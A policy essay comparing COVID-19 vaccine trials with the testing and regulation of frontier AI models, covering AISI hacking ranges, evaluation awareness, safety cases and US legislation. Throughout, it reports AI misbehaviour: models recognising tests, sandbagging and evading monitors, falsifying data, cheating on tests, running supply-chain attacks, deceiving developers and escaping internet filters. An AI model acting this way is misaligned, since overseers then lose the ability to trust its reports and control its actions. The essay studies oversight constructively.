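| Fixed product | Same vaccine throughout | Results change with tools, filters and computing budget |
| Endpoint set in advance | Symptoms plus a positive test | Clear for some hacking tests, but not for safety in general |
| Control group | Placebo | People without AI, or an earlier model |
| Blinding | Volunteers and investigators did not know who got what | The model may recognise the test |
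| Realistic sample | Tens of thousands of volunteers, with some groups left out | Invented tasks or replays of real ones |
| Follow-up | About two months before authorization | Monitoring after release, often of a model that soon has a successor |

### A fixed product and a fixed endpoint

AI testers first have to decide what the product is. Even if a model's weights stay the same, its abilities depend on its instructions, the tools it can use, the filters around it and how much computing it can use on a task. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable a model appears and how fast AI seems to be improving. A company could hold all of these fixed during a test, but the result would apply only to that combination and wouldn't cover a customer who connects the model to new tools.

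Some AI tests have endpoints as clear as those of a vaccine trial. In Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, a model has to obtain the scrambled administrator password for the research department's computers. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve attempts are enough to show that the new model succeeds reliably, because a model that failed more than about 22 percent of the time would succeed 12 times in a row less than once in 20.

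The meaning of the result is less clear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no staff were watching the network for intruders, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access than AISI intended. The endpoint also measures whether a model can break into one kind of network, not how often it would try. Unlike illness in the vaccine trials, which mattered in itself, a captured password matters only as evidence of what might happen elsewhere.

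AI endpoints also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. When GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company then built a new version of the test from 20 software flaws made public more recently.

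Changing an endpoint after seeing the results is normally suspicious, because a company could pick an easier one. OpenAI's change was sensible because the new test was fresher and probably harder. A lasting standard could not rely on a fixed set of questions, so an independent body would have to keep a stock of unused tests and replace them often. It would also have to check how models got their scores, since AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

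### A randomised trial with 153 novices

One experiment comes close to a Phase 3 trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a dangerous virus. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

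The investigators randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

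The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the investigators used a virus not known to cause disease. They registered the main outcome in advance as completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

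That is only weak evidence that AI does not help. The result rested on nine successes, compared with 170 cases of illness for Pfizer's main efficacy result. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large reduction in success, no effect, or more than a doubling. The investigators had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They would have needed about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent.

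Other results suggest that the models helped a little. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also did better on 21 of 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

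The trial shows that investigators can bring much of a drug trial's rigour to AI. Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, but the staff who judged their samples did not, because couriers mixed the two groups' samples and labelled them with codes. After the laboratory work ended, the investigators lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure. Nobody analysing the data yet knew who was in which group, so the investigators could not have used the change to favour one side.

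The results went out of date much faster than a vaccine trial's. The product changed even within the eight weeks, as the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the companies had replaced the models that most participants had used. The researchers warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

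The laboratory, the tasks and the method of judging samples go out of date more slowly than the models. A government could pay to keep such a trial running, adding new volunteers every month and giving half of them the latest models. Results would still lag by a few months, but investigators would not have to start again with each release. Most of the delay would come from the laboratory work because the trial would already be set up, just as the vaccine programme's prepared trial sites removed the wait before Phase 3.

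### When the model recognises the test

A randomised trial of this kind measures what people can do with AI. To find out what a model does by itself, testers give it tasks and observe its behaviour. Blinding fails in these tests because the model can detect that a task looks artificial. In a vaccine trial, only people need to be blinded, so that volunteers and doctors don't change how they act. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may lead it to behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

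OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports how often Astra mentioned being in a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7 percent at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests. Because of the short time and Astra's awareness of being tested, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

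OpenAI found less awareness of being tested when it built its test from real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation as it was, and had Astra write the next reply while another model simulated the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6 percent of these cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76 percent, so models occasionally suspect a test during real work too. OpenAI's and Apollo's figures come from different tasks, but replaying real work looks like a promising way to make a test less obvious.

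A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can appear safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction p of the situations it believes to be real and recognises a fraction a of tests. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − a) × p. If the model recognises half of the tests at random, the observed rate is half the true one, and testers who know this can double it to correct for the difference.

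But a model is unlikely to recognise tests at random. A test that offers an unusually good chance to steal a password may look suspicious because the chance is so good. If the model recognises every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the observed rate of misbehaviour is zero, whatever the true rate is. Testers cannot fix this by running the same test more often.

Evaluators can check whether a result holds when they exclude cases in which a model visibly recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI did this with its coding tasks. Across all the tasks, its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53 percent. Without the cases in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent. This supports the comparison, but the check covers only awareness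 that the models put into words.

The absence of any mention of a test in a model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that the model doesn't know it is being tested. When OpenAI asked models to control the form of their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time in reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When instructed to, Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without monitors noticing. However, OpenAI has not found Astra hiding complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, and most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

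More realistic tests will help only up to a point. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite AISI's initial precautions, and worked out who one of the human operators was. Testers can leave fewer clues to who is running the test, but a more capable model may need fewer of them.

### How many runs are enough?

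Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without an incident. By the rule of three, which gives the highest incident rate consistent with a clean result, its true incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers run the model 10 million times a day, there could be up to about 3,000 incidents a day. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would need 30 million runs without an incident.

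AI testers have an advantage over vaccine investigators here because they can buy more runs quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million, and with enough computers testers could finish them in a few days. Most ordinary tasks would cost much less.

Large tests have already revealed behaviour that a small test would probably have missed. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to detect the behaviour in that model.

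But 10,000 runs of a few scenarios provide less variety than 10,000 volunteers. The people in Pfizer's trial differed in age, health and genes, and some of that variety was useful even though nobody had planned it. Repeated runs of one task mostly show how the model handles that task. OpenAI's replayed coding work is more varied, but it comes from the company's own staff and includes only the next reply in each conversation, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a criminal spends a week trying to misuse the model.

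Common failures are much easier to find. In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether models attack systems outside their assigned task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to slip malicious code into their projects. At a rate of 29.2 percent, ten runs would have had about a 97 percent chance of including at least one completed attack.

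Everything outside the model was simulated, so no real software was at risk. AISI gave the model difficult hacking problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. It also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. The 29.2 percent rate was therefore measured under conditions AISI designed to bring out the behaviour, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see it.

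OpenAI's account of the AISI test gives a lower rate of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12 percent, when the instructions did not mention the internet. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 in 500. Because only the instructions changed, this suggests that clear instructions prevent most of these attacks but not all.

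Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But relying on it to make that judgment correctly would be risky, because in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted on real ones.

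AISI based this test on attacks that models had already carried out, and it regards finding new kinds of failure as an urgent and unsolved problem. Vaccine trials are better at finding unexpected problems because investigators record any illness a volunteer reports and compare the two groups afterwards. An AI test with a single endpoint can miss everything else the model does. OpenAI's monitor, which sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories, is closer to a medical record of side effects, but people still had to choose the categories.

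Follow-up is also hard because some harms will appear only after people have used a model for months or connected it to things its developer did not foresee, and testers cannot shorten that time by using more computers. By December 2026, three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI was already publishing results for GPT-6.2. Monitoring would have to continue across versions, just as health agencies kept monitoring mRNA vaccines when manufacturers updated them.

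### Capability thresholds

Companies already have one kind of written standard, the frontier safety policy. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers that have one. A typical policy names dangerous abilities and the precautions a company will take if a model has them. The companies test for these abilities during training, before release and afterwards.

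OpenAI's threshold for hacking affected its work on Astra in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. It then judged that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra anyway on 3 September, with stronger safeguards and monitoring, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

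In that sequence, the threshold forced the company to act before the public release and to protect its internal use as well. Its main weakness was that the company judged its own precautions, whereas a vaccine that missed the FDA's threshold could not expect authorization. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules in August. OpenAI had good reason to change the old rules, which were out of date, but a developer that writes its own threshold can also loosen it when a valuable model is awaiting release.

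Thresholds also depend on finding out what a model can do, and tests show only a minimum. AISI thinks the models that solved Zero Energy can probably do more than they showed. A company can reasonably conclude that its model is dangerous if it succeeds at a test, but has much less reason to conclude that the model is safe if it fails, especially if the model can deliberately do badly.

### Safety cases

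A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can challenge the weakest part.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It hoped these documents would eventually become full safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls "an aspirational north star". The requirement would address one of the largest gaps in the vaccine comparison, because a model can do harm during training, long before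 anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to models already released outside the company and only in some cases to internal ones.

The guidelines also include something like a vaccine trial's stopping rule. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious safety alert within a set time, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家. The pause does not depend on a manager being willing to interrupt an expensive run.

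Safety cases suit AI because they can combine different kinds of evidence. A developer might argue that an agent in training cannot damage outside systems because its environment is isolated and a monitor watches it. Suppose the isolation fails in one training run in 100 and the monitor misses one escape in 10. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 1,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be better at deceiving the monitor. If the monitor misses half the escapes, the rate rises to one in 200.

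A reviewer who accepts the first calculation without asking about independence will be five times too optimistic. Drug reviewers can compare a trial with hundreds of earlier ones and know roughly what tends to go wrong. AI reviewers have few earlier cases to learn from, and OpenAI concedes that each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The developer also writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. A safety case is still better than a list of test scores, because the developer has to explain why the scores are evidence of safety.

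### Staged release with monitoring

Staged release, in which a small group gets a model before everyone else, is the best available way to deal with evaluation awareness, because the users and their tasks are real. It can also reveal problems that no tester thought of.

Releasing a model to selected customers first can put a much lower ceiling on its incident rate than test runs alone. After 10,000 test runs without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If selected customers then run the model a million times, there could be about 300 incidents. If there are none, the ceiling falls to 3 in a million. A full release at 10 million runs a day would then cause at most about 30 incidents a day, compared with 3,000 under the ceiling from the test runs alone.

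All this assumes that somebody notices the incidents. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves software tools, but it found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In tests where OpenAI told it to sabotage something secretly, Astra sometimes avoided detection. A million runs without an alert may therefore include incidents that nobody noticed, which makes them weaker evidence of safety than a million runs known to be free of incidents. The later, larger group of users may also include criminals whom the developer kept out of the first group.

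The other objection is that the harm in the first stage is real. That harm is acceptable when a company can reverse the mistake, such as a bad change to a customer's software. But the first stage is not a good way to find out whether a model will help someone release a virus, because a single case may be too many. For such dangers, developers need strong evidence of safety before anyone outside the test site uses the model. They should also decide in advance what would make them stop, since it will be harder to withdraw a model once customers depend on it.

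### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company needs a government licence to sell a product, and the licence depends on experiments the government requires. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering this approach for frontier AI, and cites *An FDA for AI?*, in which Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine the comparison with drugs. The idea now has some support in the industry. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The request includes independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

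Requiring every company to get approval would remove much of the penalty for being careful, because rivals would have to wait too. It would also mean that people who did not build the model would judge it. Companies would have a reason to invest in better tests, since they could not sell a model until a regulator found the evidence convincing.

By May 2024 the FDA had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. But a device that looks for tumours in scans has a stated purpose, and investigators can count how many tumours it finds and misses. A general model has millions of purposes, so a regulator would have to decide which of them to test. A licence for "general use" based on a few dozen tests might only give people false confidence.

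Approval could also come too late or apply to the wrong thing. A rule about sales would not cover a company that uses an untested model for its own research. A regulator would also need to decide which updates require a new review. If every small change required one, companies might delay fixes that make a model safer. *Certified Safe* sets out seven recommendations to pursue before regulators apply an approval regime to frontier models. For now, approval looks most workable for specific questions, such as whether a test site can contain a model or whether a company can detect the theft of its weights.

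### Medicine had to invent its standards too

Supporters of AI trials can fairly reply that medicine also started without good standards. British researchers published their famous randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, in 1948, and Congress did not require companies to prove that drugs work until 1962. If regulators had waited for perfect methods, they might never have required trials. Companies also got better at running trials partly because the law required them to do so.

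This is a good reason to start now, but a weaker reason to expect AI standards to mature as quickly as the technology. Human bodies change very little between drug trials, so lessons from old trials stay useful for decades. AISI expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026, but it did not last the year. Medicine has also never had to test a product that might recognise the experiment, so there is no existing solution to borrow.

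Some of what is missing requires no scientific breakthrough, and governments could fix it within a year or two if they wanted to. AI has no shared definition of an incident, and no public count of incidents and uses from which to calculate a rate. Outside testers need more than the three days that Apollo had with Astra. Regulators would also have to choose a pass mark, as the FDA did with its 50 percent, and accept that the number is partly a judgement.

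A first trial could address one narrow question, such as whether a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. The developer would submit a fixed version of the model with a stated set of tools and computing budget. Outside testers would publish what they would measure and the pass mark before they saw any results, then give the new model and its predecessor the same varied tasks at a sealed site. As in the laboratory trial, the people judging the records would not know which model produced each one.

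If the new model completed 300,000 runs without an attack, its attack rate on such tasks would probably be below 1 in 100,000. The testers would still have to warn that the model might have recognised the test. If it failed, as Astra did in AISI's simulation, the government would have a specific reason to delay its release until the developer had fixed the problem.

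## Who could refuse to release an unsafe AI system?

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release an AI model. No federal official has to approve it first, and companies can decline the government's safety tests. A vaccine maker in 2020 could also hold its product back, but it needed the FDA's permission to release it. The table compares the protections around the vaccines with those around frontier models in December 2026.

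| Protection | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Frontier models in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | FDA authorization | None needed |
| Written pass mark | 50 percent efficacy and two months' median follow-up | No public federal standard |
| Outside reviewers | FDA staff and an advisory committee | CAISSI and private evaluators, if the company agrees |
| Published evidence | FDA analysis before a public hearing | Mainly the companies' own documents |
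| Company promises | Joint pledge to wait for Phase 3 results | Accord on controls, auditors and board committees |
| Power to withdraw | FDA could restrict or revoke | Export controls, used in June 2026 |
| Lawsuits over harm | Federal law blocked most of them | Ordinary liability law applies |

### The government's testers

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the closest American equivalent of the FDA's reviewers. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, describes an organisation in poor shape. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and of what the Institute for Progress proposed for it. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs both. CAISSI has stopped publishing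 its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the news agency that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so their account is less certain than the budget and the vacancy. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

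The hopeful view deserves some weight, because ten million dollars pays for few experienced testers and companies have little reason to listen to an office that the president ignores. But the president could give CAISSI money and support without seeing its findings before the public does.

The FDA was not independent of the White House in 2020 either. Its staff were able to bypass the White House that October because they had to publish briefing papers for a public hearing. CAISI holds no such hearings. If its testers thought a model was dangerous and the White House disagreed, the public might never find out.

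Congress could fix part of this by putting the centre into law, which would make it harder for a president to close or neglect it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would do more good if it also required the centre to publish its findings.

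Private evaluators could fill some of the gap, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted such evaluators' work. But the companies can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them. An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation can warn the public, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face, but it cannot make the company delay a release.

### The voluntary tests of August 2026

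On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a testing framework for the most capable models. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House had finished the framework by early August. It covers only hacking ability, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

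The FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in 21 days, but the company had already spent almost four months on its Phase 3 trial. Government AI testers would have only 30 days to both run their tests and judge the results.

The White House does not plan to publish the details of the tests. A Semafor writer notes that nobody would accept secret methods for approving drugs or testing cars, but he thinks the secrecy hides very little because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the tests are mainly useful for warning the government early about new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

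Secrecy is easier to justify in AI testing than in vaccine trials, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them. This justifies hiding the questions, but not the pass mark. The FDA published its 50 percent efficacy requirement without revealing which volunteers had received the placebo. The government could similarly publish what a model has to achieve, and later whether it did, while keeping the tests themselves secret.

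Semafor's writer compares today's AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents and new rules. He concedes that people who fear losing control of AI reject the comparison because they think the first serious accident could be the last. The comparison is only partly reassuring even for smaller accidents, because most people who died in early aircraft had chosen to fly, while Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests.

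### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, form teams to run them, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

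The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

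Under this timetable, an auditor could start work a month before any minimum standards exist. By contrast, the FDA published its efficacy requirement in June 2020, before any of the programme's Phase 3 trials began. A month's gap does little harm if the standards are good, but the companies set the standards and also choose and pay the auditor. Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

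The AI accord also promises less than the vaccine makers' pledge to wait for Phase 3 results, because none of its reported terms requires a company to hold back a model that fails a test. A company could hire an auditor, show its board a damning report and release the model anyway. The audit would still be useful, since directors who ignored it might later have to defend that decision in court.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may recommend something stronger. Its vice-chair, Scott Kupor, runs the federal government's personnel office. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he told CNBC on 12 October, according to MeriTalk. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check the findings and enforce the rules. This would clearly improve on the accord, but it would require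 officials with the technical skill to check an audit, and CAISSI has little money to hire them.

Kupor also pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. These laws give the public a protection it lacked with the vaccines, because the PREP Act blocked most lawsuits against the manufacturers. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

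The Force's membership also raises concerns about secrecy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which brings more secrecy and leaves decisions to officials' discretion. Intelligence agencies know more than most organizations about hacking and foreign spies, but they have much less practice at publishing their reasoning so that outsiders can find mistakes.

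### When companies held back

OpenAI paused or shelved its own work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in training got past the filters on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its tasks.

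Shelving a finished model is expensive, so doing it is better evidence of restraint than signing an accord. The decision also shows that a company's own tests can stop a release. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that acts outside its task. Commercial interests would be a weaker protection against a model that did exactly what its users asked, including users who are criminals.

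OpenAI also needed nobody's agreement to decide that the danger had passed and end its August pause after two weeks. AstraZeneca, by contrast, could not restart its American trial in 2020 until the FDA agreed, which took almost seven weeks.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. An early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy implied that it would pause if its models became more capable than it could show to be safe, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. By 2025 the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally, and would no longer stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

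A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the public gets a dangerous model anyway and loses a developer that might have made a safer one. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them stops. The vaccine makers avoided this problem in 2020 by making their promise together. The AI companies also signed their accord together, so they could have avoided it too if the accord had included a promise to wait.

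Staff can also refuse. Peter Marks's threat to resign mattered in 2020 because a vaccine was useless if people would not take it. In 2026 an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned of the dangers of AI. The Associated Press reports that Trump then made a series of policy changes, but does not establish that the resignation caused them. Such a protest may affect politics, but it is less likely to stop a release, because a company can use a model internally or sell it to a few large customers without first winning the public's trust.

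### Laws in force and bills in Congress

Binding rules are strongest in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, fine the company and require it to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. Companies do not need its approval before releasing a model. In the United States, Illinois has an audit law, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state has a review like the FDA's.

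The federal government has already forced one withdrawal of AI models without using a law written for AI safety. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, reports that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

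So officials can act within days when they want to. Export controls are still a poor substitute for a safety rule, because they are meant to keep technology away from foreigners and contain no safety standard that a model could meet. When the CDC and FDA paused the Janssen vaccine in 2021, they published the number of cases and held public meetings before lifting the pause. Companies and customers could see why the agencies had acted and what had changed.

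A stronger federal law will probably have to wait for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, by 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

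Several bills would give someone in government the power to block the release of an unsafe AI system. MeriTalk describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November. The other bills in the table appear in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Bill | What it would stop | Who would act | If officials do nothing |
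|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use or release that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | The company can carry on |
| American AI Security Act | Release, or a major change to a released model, before a review | National Security Agency (NSA), under Commerce Department rules | The company can release after the deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that have caused certain catastrophes | Homeland Security secretary | The system keeps running |
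| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced development for now | Congress, until it creates a safety agency | The pause continues |

The last column matters most for the comparison with vaccines. If the FDA does nothing, the public does not get the product. Under the first three bills, doing nothing favours release, and officials have to find the danger. The fourth bill reverses this, so a slow or hostile Congress could block even safe systems for years.

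The American AI Security Act comes closest to the FDA's review. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious hacking, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. The company could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations, but it could also release it if the government missed its deadline.

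Because of that exception, the review works only if the agency has enough staff. If the NSA examined one model at a time and took the full 60 days for each, it could finish about six reviews a year. If six companies each submitted a new or substantially changed model every two months, the agency would receive 36 a year, and 30 of them could be released unreviewed. The deadline reasonably protects companies from an agency that stalls, but Congress would also have to pay for enough testers. Otherwise, a president who disliked the reviews could defeat them by leaving posts empty.

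The FRONTIER Act has the separate advantage of covering internal use as well as release. A test before public release would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased models from reaching Hugging Face. An emergency order could stop such work, though only if the commerce secretary knew about it in time. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and undergo independent audits. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, its Republican co-author, has not agreed to her changes.

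Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who wants strong rules, expects that to be hard. He thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections, could pass sooner. These would help outsiders learn about an unsafe model but would not give them the power to stop it.

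### When the state is the sponsor

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under such a program, the government would judge its own AI system. There would be no separate company that could refuse to submit the system for review, and secrecy might keep most people from knowing it existed.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes separating the people who develop AI models from those who judge their safety. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid training a model with more computing power than before, or using a new model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Technical teams would have to make a safety case at fixed checkpoints, including before training began and before anyone used the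 model internally. The most serious decisions would require more than a simple majority.

Earlier boards of this kind have had less power. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered the use of the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites, can inspect them and require the Energy Department to respond to its recommendations, but the department can reject them. The Senate must confirm the board's five members, and no more than three can belong to one party. The proposal suggests choosing the AI board in a similar way.

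Anyone on a technical team, however junior, could also halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and immediate danger, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. The rule carries some risk of sabotage or false alarms, but it seems sensible because catching a model that is trying to escape is worth an unnecessary stop of an hour.

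Staff who disagreed with a decision could also challenge it anonymously through a representative. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process in which a three-person panel reviews technical objections. Such channels would matter more in a secret project than they did in 2020, when the press, the companies and outside scientists could object in public. Existing whistleblower law may not be enough, because it protects federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", and AI experts often disagree about whether a danger meets that standard.

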